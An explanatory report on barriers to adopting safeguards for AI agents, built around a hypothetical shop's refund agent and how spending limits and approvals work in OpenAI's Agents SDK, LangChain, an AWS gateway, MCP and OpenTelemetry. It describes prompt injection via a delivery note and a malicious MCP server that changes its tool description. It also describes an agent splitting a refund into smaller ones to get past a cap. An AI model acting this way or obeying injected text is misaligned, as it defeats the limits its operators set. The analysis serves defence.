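# Barriers to adopting safeguards for AI agents: fragmented tools, missing standards and false security from automated checks

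## AI agents, their safeguards and the three barriers

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools in pursuit of a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to read, an agent can send an email, change a database record or pay out money. Companies use agents to write and run code, browse websites, answer customers and move data between business systems. The term has no settled definition, and Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, considers this partly healthy while designs are still changing. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a description similar to the one above: at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools "to take a range of discretionary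 actions". Developers usually get much of that software from a ready-made agent framework, which runs the model in a loop, passes its requests to tools and returns the results.

A safeguard is any measure that prevents, limits, detects or documents harmful agent actions. Many exist, and a good number come from ordinary computer security. But organisations adopt them unevenly, and people who buy agents or are affected by their decisions often have little evidence that the safeguards work. Three explanations recur: safeguards depend on one framework or vendor, nobody has agreed what counts as adequate, and people trust automated checks more than they should.

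### One refund, step by step

A hypothetical online shop has an agent that answers customers and is allowed to refund up to $200. Developers are already building such agents. On a forum for the shop platform Shopify, one developer asked *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*. The developer had so far planned a hard cap on each refund, an automatic pause after a run of errors, and a receipt for every action.

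The first safeguard is testing before release. The developer runs the agent through sample conversations, some of them hostile, and counts how often it pays when it should not. Testing can keep a bad design from reaching customers, but it covers only the situations that someone thought to include.

A customer then writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the $60 back. The framework combines the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message and a list of available tools into one text for the model. A guardrail, an automated check on an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls, can inspect the message at this point. The standing instructions may also contain a rule such as "never refund more than the order value". That rule is weak protection because, as Microsoft points out in introducing its own control software for agents, it sits in the same text as the customer's words and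 anything an attacker has inserted.

Next, the model decides what to do and produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. The first call is to look up the order, and the call on the next pass through the loop is to refund $60. No money has moved yet, because a tool call is only text that names a function and its inputs, and ordinary software must still process it before any payment is made. Training is the safeguard that acts on the decision itself. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when it is unsure what the user wants. Anthropic also describes ways to make agents flag actions that are hard to undo, but concedes that none is fully reliable alone.

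Several safeguards can act on the tool call before it runs:

- Permissions determine what the agent can do at all. If the refund tool can pay only the card that bought the kettle, no wording of the request will send the money to a stranger.
- A fixed-rule guardrail enforces an explicit rule in ordinary code. It compares the amount with $200 and refuses $201 every time.
- A model-based guardrail asks a trained model whether the request looks fraudulent. It can catch cases for which nobody wrote a rule, and it can misjudge.
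- Human approval holds the call until a member of staff confirms it, perhaps only above a certain amount.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) calls the two sorts of guardrail symbolic and neural. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, distinguishes more broadly between deterministic and probabilistic controls in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026).

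The call now runs, ideally in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach. A sandbox can stop a hijacked agent from copying the shop's customer list to an outside server, but it will not prevent a mistaken refund.

Finally, the tool returns a result, which the framework adds to the text that the model reads. Attackers often use this step for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. Suppose the order record includes a delivery note in which the customer typed a command to refund every earlier order too. The command then reaches the model inside what looks like routine data from the shop's own system. A guardrail can check the result before the model reads it, and another can check the agent's closing message to the customer, because the company may be liable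 for errors in it. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, a case that *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts, a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable for wrong information its chatbot had given about bereavement fares.

Throughout the task, logs record the message, the model's requests, each verdict and the payment, so that someone can reconstruct what happened. Microsoft's design allows checks at eight points in such a task: start-up, input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, final output and shutdown.

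Which safeguard matters most depends on what has gone wrong. Anthropic divides an agent into four layers (the model, its tools, the software loop around them, and the environment in which they run) and argues that the last two largely determine how much damage a failure does. The same successful prompt injection does much less damage in a tight sandbox than where the agent holds broad credentials. Some harm also occurs without a malfunction or an attack. In Anthropic's example, a user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only the emails that fit both descriptions. The agent deletes every email that fits either one, and every permission check passes because the user gave it access to the mailbox.

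### Whether a safeguard exists, works and leaves evidence

If the shop owner in the example bought the agent from a vendor, a $200 cap in the vendor's code protects her whether or not she knows about it. If she can also inspect the rule, see a log of refused refunds that the vendor could not have edited, or read an independent tester's results, the cap gives her a reason to rely on the agent. A trust-enabling safeguard is one that also gives someone outside the developer's team evidence they can rely on. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term.

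Whether a safeguard exists, whether it works and whether an outsider can tell are therefore separate questions. On the first, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares four open-source agents and finds that each has only some of the known security mechanisms. Combining the mechanisms already present in the four would improve security without new research. The UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* found that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that only 24% of those had security measures for its risks. The 24% figure covers all kinds of AI and includes firms that were only considering it, so it is a rough guide to agents.

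The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attacks designed to get around safeguards succeed less often than they used to but still relatively often, and that little is known about how well safeguards work across real-world uses.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents the technical and safety features of 30 deployed agents. Of these, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no published information about third-party testing. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four had a published safety evaluation of their behaviour. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, so these figures measure what a buyer can find out, not how many developers skipped testing.

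### Slow agents and slow safeguards

In this literature, "adoption" can mean the use of agents or the use of safeguards by companies that deploy them. Fortune (2025), reporting on a roundtable of company insiders, was referring to agents when it described a lack of trust "slowing adoption to a crawl". Commenters who answered NIST's request widely agreed that security concerns are a barrier to adopting agents, according to *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). NIST asked about safeguards separately, with one question on threats as barriers to using agents and another on impediments to adopting security practices.

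The use of agents can grow faster than the use of safeguards. *Agent Security RFI*, a response to NIST from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warns that without mature frameworks, agent adoption will either stall under excessive caution or grow unchecked until there is a serious breach.

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest look at the second case, based on interviews with 35 IBM developers working on agent products. Twenty-two said safeguards added engineering cost, ten said the work competed with business priorities, and nine cited time pressure. Twelve described a trade-off with the agent's performance, one of whom said, "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is." All 35 worked for one company and had already tried to address such risks, so developers elsewhere may do less. All of these reasons can apply without any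 of the three barriers, since a team can have a portable, standardised, well-tested safeguard and still put a new feature first.

### The three barriers

The first barrier is fragmentation. Developers write a safeguard for one framework's interfaces, so a company that uses three frameworks must write and maintain it three times. The argument is that each rewrite makes a team more likely to skip the safeguard or implement it differently, and that a security department has no single place to check the result. Microsoft reports that customers were patching together such checks throughout their code. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) adds that when safety logic is scattered through program code, a compliance reviewer cannot easily establish what an agent may do, and that a company whose agents depend on one library is stuck if the library changes. Both sources propose their own format as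 the solution, so their diagnosis calls for some caution. The IBM interviews support part of it. Engineering effort was a very common complaint, but it included the work of adding and maintaining any control, and Lee and colleagues did not isolate the work of moving a control between frameworks. Fifteen of the developers also described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they saw as outside their job, and a common format would not settle who is responsible for those risks.

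The second barrier is the absence of standards. A standard is a published specification, agreed through a recognised process, against which people can compare products or organisations. If nobody has defined "adequate", buyers cannot ask for it, careful developers cannot show that their products are better than careless ones' products, and money spent on safeguards wins few customers. Anthropic wrote to NIST that tool builders have no shared baseline for what "secure enough" looks like. It said there was a significant gap in ways to assess security, more than in security technology, and that buyers in regulated sectors cannot make informed decisions about risk without standard measures. Ten of the 35 IBM developers struggled with risk assessment, and one, whose agent dealt with legal compliance, saw "almost no way" to call an output correct or incorrect. *Containing the Autonomous Operator*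 (2026) lists narrower technical gaps, including a common format for requests to authorise a tool call, signed descriptions of tools, and a way to carry a user's identity along a chain of agents. Anthropic, which sells agents and has an interest in light rules, warns that prescribing designs now could lock in poor ones.

The third barrier, false security from automated checks, arises when a team installs a guardrail, watches actions pass, and concludes that it has dealt with the problem. The team then sees less reason to add tighter permissions, isolation or human review, and a buyer who hears that every action passes a safety check may stop asking questions. On this account, a weak safeguard crowds out stronger ones. It may also speed up the adoption of agents, whereas missing standards would slow it in a bank or a hospital. The IBM developers were warier than this account predicts. Seventeen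 worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls relied on language models, and one called such a check "another point of failure". This distrust can also slow the adoption of safeguards, since a team that doubts every available check has little reason to install one.

### What a pass means

How much confidence a passed check deserves is partly a matter of arithmetic. Two error rates describe a check. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks. The shop owner looking at an approved refund wants a third number: of the actions that pass, how many are harmful? That depends on the two error rates and also on how many harmful actions reach the check. If *h* is the harmful share of all actions, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

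harmful share of passed actions = *hm* / (*hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*))

Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of the agent's actions are harmful in ordinary use, and that the check misses 15% of those and blocks 1% of harmless ones. Then attackers find the shop, and half of all actions become harmful. The check now misses 60% of the harmful actions because the attackers word their requests to get past it.

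| Per 10,000 actions | Ordinary use | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 200 | 5,000 |
| Harmful actions that pass | 30 | 3,000 |
| Harmless actions that pass | 9,702 | 4,950 |
| Harmful share of passed actions | about 0.3% | about 38% |

A passed action is more than a hundred times as likely to be harmful in the second column as in the first, even though the software reports the same "pass" in both. Neither change alone would produce so large an increase. If half the actions were harmful but the miss rate stayed at 15%, about 13% of passed actions would be harmful. If the miss rate rose to 60% but only 2% of actions were harmful, the share would be about 1.2%.

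An owner who measured the check in a quiet month and still treats each passed action as 99.7% likely to be safe has false assurance, meaning more confidence than a passed check supports. The check is still useful then, because it stops 2,000 of 5,000 harmful actions. In quiet months, it blocks 98 harmless actions along with 170 harmful ones. More than a third of its refusals therefore affect customers who did nothing wrong, which gives the shop a reason to loosen it.

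By contrast, if every refund passes through the line of code that sets the $200 cap, and the code is correct, no single refund can exceed that amount, however many attackers there are and however they word their requests. If the 3,000 harmful actions that got through were all refunds, they could then cost the shop at most $600,000. The cap does not stop fraudulent claims for smaller amounts, such as $60 for a kettle.

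## One spending rule in three agent frameworks

Suppose the shop raises its agent's refund limit to $500 and requires a member of staff to approve anything larger. Software can enforce this rule without a model's judgement, because it only has to compare two numbers and wait for the staff member's answer. This safeguard should therefore be among the easiest to move from one framework to another.

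A developer could put the spending rule in at least three places. The first is OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software library for building agents. The second is LangChain, another such library, whose companion LangGraph runs the agent and stores its state. The third is a gateway, a separate service between agents and their tools that checks each call. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one, and announced in March 2026 that security and compliance teams could set rules there without changing the agent's code (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*).

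### The rule in OpenAI's Agents SDK

In the SDK, the developer can set the refund tool to need approval for every call or write a function that decides call by call. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for Python, that function receives the call's inputs, its identifier and the run context, which is data the shop's program keeps alongside the conversation. The shop's function needs one line, which requires approval if the amount is over 500.

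When the model requests a $600 refund, the SDK runs this function before the tool. It then holds the payment and gives the shop's program the agent's name, the tool's name and the inputs. A clerk approves or rejects the refund, and the run resumes where it stopped. The clerk can take days, because the program can save the paused run in a database. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for JavaScript recommends installing two versions of the SDK side by side if the shop may upgrade while approvals are pending.

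The same guide describes an "always approve" option, which approves all calls to the same tool for the rest of the run. If a clerk chooses it for a $600 refund, a $5,000 refund ten minutes later in the same run goes through without another approval, so a shop should probably hide that option.

Agents often hand work to other agents, for instance from a support agent to a billing agent. Approvals apply across the whole run, including after a handoff. But the mark is set on the individual tool, so a billing agent with its own unmarked refund function would pay without pausing. The SDK's guardrails cover less of the run. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain and output guardrails only for the one that produces the final answer. By default, an input guardrail also runs at the same time as the agent, and OpenAI's *Guardrails*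 guide warns that a tool may already have run by the time the guardrail detects a problem. Tool guardrails do run before the call, but only on developer-defined functions, not on the SDK's built-in tools for running commands or operating a computer. OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that causes the effect.

OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* describes a trace that is on by default and records model calls, tool calls, handoffs and guardrails. The saved run also contains the approvals. In OpenAI's example code, the approve command does not include the approver's name, so a shop that wants to show an auditor who approved a payment has to record the name itself.

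### The rule in LangChain

LangChain handles approvals in middleware, which is code that wraps the agent's loop. The developer lists the tools that need review and can add a condition on each call's inputs, according to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* guide. If the condition is a refund over $500, the agent pauses before the tool issues one.

The clerk reviewing a call has more choices than in OpenAI's flow. Besides approving or rejecting the call, the clerk can edit it, for example to lower the refund from $600 to $480, or respond in place of the tool. Responding suits tools that ask a person a question. LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action, because the model receives the clerk's message as a successful result. If the clerk responded "too much, ask for photos", the agent could tell the customer that the refund had gone through.

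LangChain checks the condition again when the agent resumes. If the condition is then false, the tool runs regardless of the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. This is harmless with a fixed $500 threshold, since the amount in the call stays the same. A newer mode, which pauses each call separately, can cause double payments. If the shop's program sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the others can run while their pauses still look unanswered. Answering them again runs those tools twice. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default. It tells developers to check answers before sending them together, or to send them one at a time.

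Developers attach the middleware to an agent when they create it. A shop with a separate billing agent should therefore attach and test it there too, rather than rely on the support agent's copy. The record is the saved state of the conversation, kept in whatever storage the developer chose. LangChain offers in-memory storage for testing, but a shop that left it in place would lose its pending approvals when the program restarted.

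### The rule in a gateway

AWS's gateway uses less information about the conversation and more about the caller. Its rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language, and can refer to the identity in the caller's login token, the tool, the gateway and the inputs of the call. The gateway refuses everything by default, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses a refund tool as its example. In its description, only a user named John may process refunds, and only of "$500 or less". The code below the description tests whether the amount is less than 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500, which the description allows. A nearly identical AWS example replaces John with an account called "refund-agent". The rule can therefore identify either a person or the agent itself, and a shop learns very different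 things about who asked for the money in each case.

A more serious gap is that Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so the simplest translation of the shop's rule is "no refund above $500", which leaves out the part about a person. To restore that part, the shop needs rules that depend on earlier actions in the same session, which AWS's *Temporal policies* describes. In AWS's example, an agent may sell shares only if an approval tool returned "approved" for the same stock and the same number of shares within the past hour. The shop could do the same for refunds, but it would have to build the approval tool and make sure that a person answers it, because the gateway checks only that the tool returned the right value.

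That example also lets one approval cover several identical sales within the hour. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a single-use version, which refuses a payment if another has completed since the approval. Because this version counts only completed payments, two refunds sent at the same moment could presumably both pass.

The gateway handles inheritance best. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says the gateway applies the same enforcement to every call that goes through it, however the developer built the agent. An OpenAI agent, a LangChain agent and one written from scratch would all have the same spending limit. An agent that has its own password for the payment service can bypass the gateway and call the service directly, so the shop also has to block direct access.

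| | OpenAI Agents SDK | LangChain | AWS gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information available to the check | Inputs of the call and the shop's own run data | Inputs of the call | Caller's identity, tool and inputs; session history if the shop adds a temporal rule |
| Can it stop the refund first? | Yes, and wait for a person | Yes, and wait for a person | Yes, by refusing; approval needs a separate tool |
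| Which other agents does it cover? | Any in the same run that use the marked tool | Those to which developers attach the middleware | All whose calls go through the gateway |
| Record | Trace by default, approvals in the saved run | Saved state in storage the developer chooses | Metrics by default, traces once someone enables them |

### Two refunds of $450

A customer is now owed $900 for a damaged table, and the agent requests two refunds of $450. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because if a gateway refuses $900 and returns the refusal to the model, the model may try smaller amounts to finish its task.

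All three versions let both refunds through, because each compares the amount of a single call with $500. Better code in any of the frameworks would not change that, because the rule does not specify whether "refund" means one payment or the total refunded on an order.

Catching the split refund requires a running total. In OpenAI's SDK, the approval function could read one from the run context or look up the order in the shop's database. LangChain's condition is also ordinary code and could do the same lookup, but the check can fail because of timing in two ways. One occurs in the default mode, where LangChain checks all the calls in a turn before running any of them. If the model requests both refunds at once and the total covers only completed refunds, the total is zero at each check and both refunds pass.

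The other way involves the check that LangChain repeats on resuming. Suppose the shop's condition is "more than $500 on this order within an hour". The agent refunds $450 at 2:00 and requests another $450 at 2:50, which would bring the total to $900, so it pauses. At 3:10 a clerk rejects the request. LangChain then runs the condition again, but the 2:00 refund is now more than an hour old, so the total is only $450 and the condition is false. The tool then pays the refund that the clerk rejected. A shop can avoid this by keeping the total calculated when the agent first asks, but its developers need to have read that paragraph of the guide.

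AWS's gateway can add up amounts across a session without any code in the agent. In AWS's example, a rule forbids transfers once the total over five minutes reaches 3,000, so the third transfer of 1,000 fails. A similar rule for the shop would allow the first $450 and refuse the second. But the total covers only one session, and the program calling the gateway supplies the session's identifier, so a new session starts from zero. AWS says that its limit on the number of calls, which has the same weakness, is not a security control against a determined caller. The longest window is 24 hours, so a customer who returns two days later about the same table gets another $450. Changing the temporal rules also ends the open sessions and discards their totals.

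The most reliable place to catch a split refund is outside all three products, in the service that makes the payment. If that service adds up everything already refunded on the order and blocks any refund that would take the total past $500 without a stored approval, the same limit applies to new sessions, other agents and careless clerks. OpenAI's advice about validation also supports putting the check there. A shop that rents its payment system may have to put its own small program in front of it. Code in the agent's framework still has to turn the refusal into a request to a member of staff and wait for the reply, so part of the work remains framework-specific.

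### Why the rule stays where someone wrote it

The most immediate reason is that the products represent the same event differently. OpenAI's SDK returns a list of interruptions and a run state, LangChain issues an interrupt with its own set of permitted answers, and AWS evaluates a caller, an action and a resource. An approval screen built for one needs a translator to work with the others. Companies that sell safeguards write these translators one framework at a time. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* is an adapter for certain versions of OpenAI's SDK. It can check calls to the developer's own tools but has no helper for approvals, which this shop needs.

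The rule also differs between gateways. PolicyLayer, which sells a gateway, published a $1,000 refund rule in both Cedar and its own format to show how similar the two formats are. Its Cedar version names the refund action and the amount differently from AWS's documentation. These names matter because rules must fit a schema that the gateway generates from its connected tools, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*. A rule written for one shop's refund tool will not fit another shop's without changes, even if both shops use the same gateway product.

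Products from a single vendor can also differ in this way. OpenAI tells developers that applications built on the Agents SDK do not automatically get Auto-review, the automatic reviewer in its coding agent, Codex. Its hosted Agents API produces another kind of record, made up of sessions, turns and steps. OpenAI's *Tracing* guide explains how to export these records in a shared format. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) lists the lack of interoperability among monitoring and audit tools as one of the gaps in the field. The paper does not measure this, but the documentation makes the claim plausible.

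*The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, a paper by Snap employees, argues that the deeper cause is that frameworks mix up what an agent is (its tools, limits and permissions) with the code that runs it. A LangChain agent is a Python script built around LangChain's classes, an agent in Microsoft's AutoGen uses different classes, and one on a trading desk might be written in C++ and resemble neither. The paper calls the result "Agent Configuration Balkanization" and says it causes lock-in and makes auditing difficult. A company that wants to move an agent from Python to Java must also rewrite it, and so ends up maintaining the same logic twice.

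They propose describing the agent in a data file that any compatible program can load, much as engineers describe servers for Kubernetes, a system that then sets them up to match. They argue from software design and do not measure how often companies rewrite safeguards or what it costs them. The format would also have to cover more than their sample file does. That file lists which tools a code-reviewing agent may use and caps how much text it consumes, but it sets no condition on the inputs to a tool call, so it could not express a $500 limit.

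Vendors have limited reasons to close the gap. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* promotes a loop that the company maintains and improves alongside its models, and OpenAI also offers a sandbox. Customers who rely on the checks in that package have one more reason to stay, and OpenAI would gain little by making those checks work in a competitor's loop. This is an inference from commercial interest, and some evidence points the other way. AWS publishes Cedar as open source, and the language for its temporal rules is also open source, although the rules work only if the gateway and all its tools are in one AWS account and region.

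Divided responsibility makes this worse. The model's developer can train it to ask before spending money but does not know the shop's limit. The payment tool's maker can add up refunds but does not know which clerk may approve them. The shop knows its limit and which clerk may approve refunds, but it may not control the model or the payment system. When the parts do not fit together, the vendors leave the customer to connect them. OpenAI tells developers to add review and enforcement to their own software, and AWS tells them to write code that passes an identity token through any component AWS does not run. Developers who feel limited ownership of other teams' components, as those at IBM did, could easily leave that code unwritten.

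### Teams that use no framework

This assumes that the developer uses a framework. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied how companies build agents that real users depend on. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and six running pilots. They also surveyed 306 practitioners and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use.

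Of the 20 teams, 17 had built their agents in-house and called the model directly, while the other three used an outside framework. The 17 teams receive none of the safeguards that come with OpenAI's SDK or LangChain, and if they want an agent to pause for approval, they have to write the pause themselves. In the survey, by contrast, 61% of respondents with deployed systems used a framework, most commonly LangChain and LangGraph (25%). The two figures come from different samples and can't be combined into one estimate. Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through their own professional contacts at large technology companies and then searched more widely, and they ask readers not to treat the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. The interviews show that building in-house is normal among some serious users of agents, but not that 85% of agents lack a framework.

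Many of those teams still had safeguards that limited what the agent could do, such as read-only access, sandboxes or permissions that matched the user's. Among the surveyed systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The interviewed teams put quality and correctness ahead of security, and treated security largely as a by-product of these limits. In the survey, 38% named core technical performance as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance.

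Their reasons for avoiding frameworks suggest which kinds of safeguard could reach them. Some teams needed a close fit with their company's own systems, and others found the basic loop simple enough to write themselves. At some companies, security policy banned certain outside libraries. Such a policy can rule out a safeguard supplied as a library, whatever the safeguard does. A gateway or a check in the payment service could still work, because neither has to run inside the agent's program. The evidence is a year old and the field moves fast, but bans on outside libraries tend to last.

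### Whether one shared safeguard would be better

Having different designs has some benefits. LangChain lets a reviewer correct a call, OpenAI's approvals still apply when work passes from one agent to another, and AWS keeps totals without code in the agent. Some of these features might not exist if everyone had settled early on one design. Also, if every company used the same approval code, a bug that ignored some rejections would affect them all at once.

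Suppose, for illustration, that ten frameworks have equal numbers of users and the approval code in each has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one framework has one, and practically no chance that all ten do. If the frameworks share one implementation with the same 5% chance of a flaw, there is a 95% chance that no users are exposed and a 5% chance that all of them are. On average, 5% of users are exposed either way, but separate implementations make it very unlikely that everyone is exposed at once. This matters a great deal if an attacker can reuse one trick everywhere.

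Sharing could also change the 5%. More people would examine the common code, and one fix would protect every user, whereas ten separate teams would have to find and fix their own mistakes. But attackers would also have more reason to study the common code. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger for agent safeguards.

The assumption of independence is weak too. Of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models, and ten named models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Model-based guardrails in different frameworks may therefore depend on the same few models and fail on the same inputs. Fixed rules can also fail together. Three separately designed products all allowed the two $450 refunds because they shared the same faulty rule.

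The usual reply is that companies could agree on how to state a rule and how to report a request for approval, and still write their own code to enforce the rule. Auton follows this principle by separating the data file from the program that loads it, and Cedar follows it in part, since anyone may build software that reads Cedar policies. A bug in one company's program would then affect only that company's customers. This answers much of the objection about shared flaws, though a mistake in the agreed specification would still affect everyone.

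It also makes the interface's content important. An interface that offered only "allow" and "deny" would drop the person's decision from the shop's rule, as basic Cedar does. It would need a third answer, "wait", and a guarantee that a rejection is final however long the clerk takes. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used common format for connecting agents to tools, shows that competitors can agree on how to pass a call along, but agreeing on when to stop one is a bigger task. A common set of test cases might help more with that than a common file format. The cases could include a refund of exactly $500, two of $450 in the same turn, and a rejection that arrives after the time window has closed. Each vendor could keep its own code, and buyers could see which products paid the refunds in each test.

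## Model Context Protocol and OpenTelemetry: shared formats without shared safeguards

Two projects already offer agent developers some shared formats. Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines a single way for agents to connect to tools, so a payment company can write one connector instead of one for each framework. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project for recording what software does while it runs, and its contributors are drafting common names for the steps an agent takes. If incompatible software stops safeguards from spreading, their adoption should have risen most where developers use these formats.

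### A refund over MCP

Suppose the shop's payment company offers refunds through an MCP server, a program that makes tools available to agents. The shop's application contains an MCP client, which exchanges messages with the server for the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification released on 28 July 2026, sets out the exchange.

The client first asks the server for a list of tools. The server may return only those that the caller's credentials cover. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that lists its inputs and their types. The refund tool might take an order number and an amount in cents. The server can also attach annotations, yes-or-no hints about whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world.

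The model reads these descriptions and chooses the refund tool. The client then sends a call with the tool's name and inputs, such as 45000 (in cents) for $450. On web connections, the client also puts the tool's name in a header, a label outside the message body, so a gateway can block the tool without reading the body.

The server can return a result, an error or a request for more input. If it needs more input, it holds the call, sends a question such as "Do you confirm this refund?", and waits for the client to repeat the call with the answer. Errors include refusals under a business rule, and the specification recommends passing these to the model so that it can retry with corrected inputs. Retrying helps when the model has mistyped a date, but it is risky when the model could get around a refund limit by splitting the refund into smaller ones.

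### What MCP requires and what it leaves open

| | Compulsory | Recommended or optional | Implementer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Servers must have "proper access controls" | The protocol's login framework | Which caller may refund how much |
| User consent | Nothing in the rules on tools | A person who can refuse calls, confirmation prompts, a view of the inputs before the call | Which actions are sensitive, what the prompt shows, who answers it |
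| Trust in tool descriptions | Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Annotations themselves, and notice that the list of tools has changed | Which servers to trust, and whether a changed tool needs fresh approval |

Of the three, authorisation has developed furthest. MCP had no framework for it until March 2025, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. The current one builds on OAuth, a widely used system for giving one program limited access to an account in another. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists further checks added in the July revision, such as a rule that a client must not reuse credentials from one login service with another. These checks help identify the caller and the service that authenticated it, but they don't limit what the caller may spend. The page on tools does not define "proper" access controls either, so a company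 could let any logged-in agent refund any amount and still argue that it complies.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed the protocol in May 2026, before that revision. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) found that many implementations had no authentication, and that those with it often did not separate permission to read data from permission to change or delete it.

The previous revision was firmer on consent. In its November 2025 overview, Model Context Protocol (2025) stated that hosts, the applications that contain MCP clients, "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but acknowledged a few lines later that the protocol cannot enforce this. Enforcement is difficult partly in principle, because a payment server receives the same message whether a clerk read the prompt carefully, clicked without looking, or never saw it because the application answered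 automatically.

Clients can also trust tool descriptions only so far, because the server's owner writes the annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review what use a client could make of a flag it could not trust. The maintainers chose to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. In a March 2026 post, they acknowledged that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway.

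A description can also change after the user has approved the tool. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp tool and a malicious MCP server. The malicious server offered a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The agent then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages. The July 2026 specification forbids servers from changing their set of tools as a side effect of other requests, but an attacker who controls a server has no reason to follow that rule.

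### From Anthropic to the Linux Foundation

Anthropic released MCP as an open-source project in November 2024, and its rivals quickly adopted the protocol. The trade publication TechInformed cites Anthropic's list of products that support MCP, which includes ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code. In December 2025, Anthropic transferred the protocol's governance to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects.

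The transfer placed MCP under a neutral organization but did not replace its leaders. PPC Land (2026) names David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, who have both worked at Anthropic, as lead maintainers. The core maintainers include Nick Cooper of OpenAI. Contributors propose changes in public, numbered documents, and MLOps Community reports that a proposed change to the standard must pass formal conformance tests. A policy introduced in July 2026 requires the maintainers to give at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature.

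The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the official software kits when they released the July revision. Automated systems download the same package many times, so the figure doesn't show how many companies use MCP, but it does show that MCP is far past the proposal stage. MCP is also close to being a full standard, with a published text, a public process and conformance tests. A buyer can use it to check that two products exchange messages correctly, but not that either has adequate safeguards.

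### The same refund in an OpenTelemetry trace

A trace is the record of one task. It consists of spans, one for each step, and each span has a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions specify what those fields are called. For the $450 refund, with invented values and the span names that the monitoring company Honeycomb lists in its documentation, a trace might contain:

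| Span | Some of its fields |
|---|---|
| `invoke_agent refund-assistant` | `gen_ai.operation.name`: invoke_agent<br>`gen_ai.provider.name`: openai<br>`gen_ai.agent.version`: 2.1.0<br>`gen_ai.conversation.id`: conv_8841 |
| `chat model-a` | `gen_ai.operation.name`: chat<br>`gen_ai.request.model`: model-a<br>`gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`: 1840 |
| `execute_tool issue_refund` | `gen_ai.operation.name`: execute_tool<br>`gen_ai.tool.name`: issue_refund |
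| `chat model-a` | `gen_ai.operation.name`: chat<br>`gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`: 95 |

An engineer can see from this that the agent called the model, ran the refund tool and called the model again. The trace would also show how long each step took and roughly what it cost. It does not contain the $450 figure, which would be in the text of the messages between the agent and the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes recording that text opt-in, with a warning that it is likely to include personal data. The agent's standing instructions and tool definitions are also opt-in. On the span for the whole agent run, only the type of operation and the name of the AI provider are always required.

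Few fields in OpenTelemetry's agent conventions are stable. In a copy from April 2026, the only stable ones were the error type and the server's address and port, which also apply to ordinary software. Every field that begins with `gen_ai` had the status "Development", so its name or meaning could still change. The project moved the conventions into their own repository in June. As of 21 August they were still in development and had no official release, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, which Wang (2026) wrote for TrueFoundry, a company that sells an AI gateway.

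Changes of this kind have already made records inconsistent. The field for the AI provider was once called `gen_ai.system`. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced it with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry advises developers of existing recording software not to switch versions by default, to avoid breaking users' dashboards. Two products can therefore both follow the project's advice and record the same fact under different names, so an investigator who searches for only one name will miss the records that use the other.

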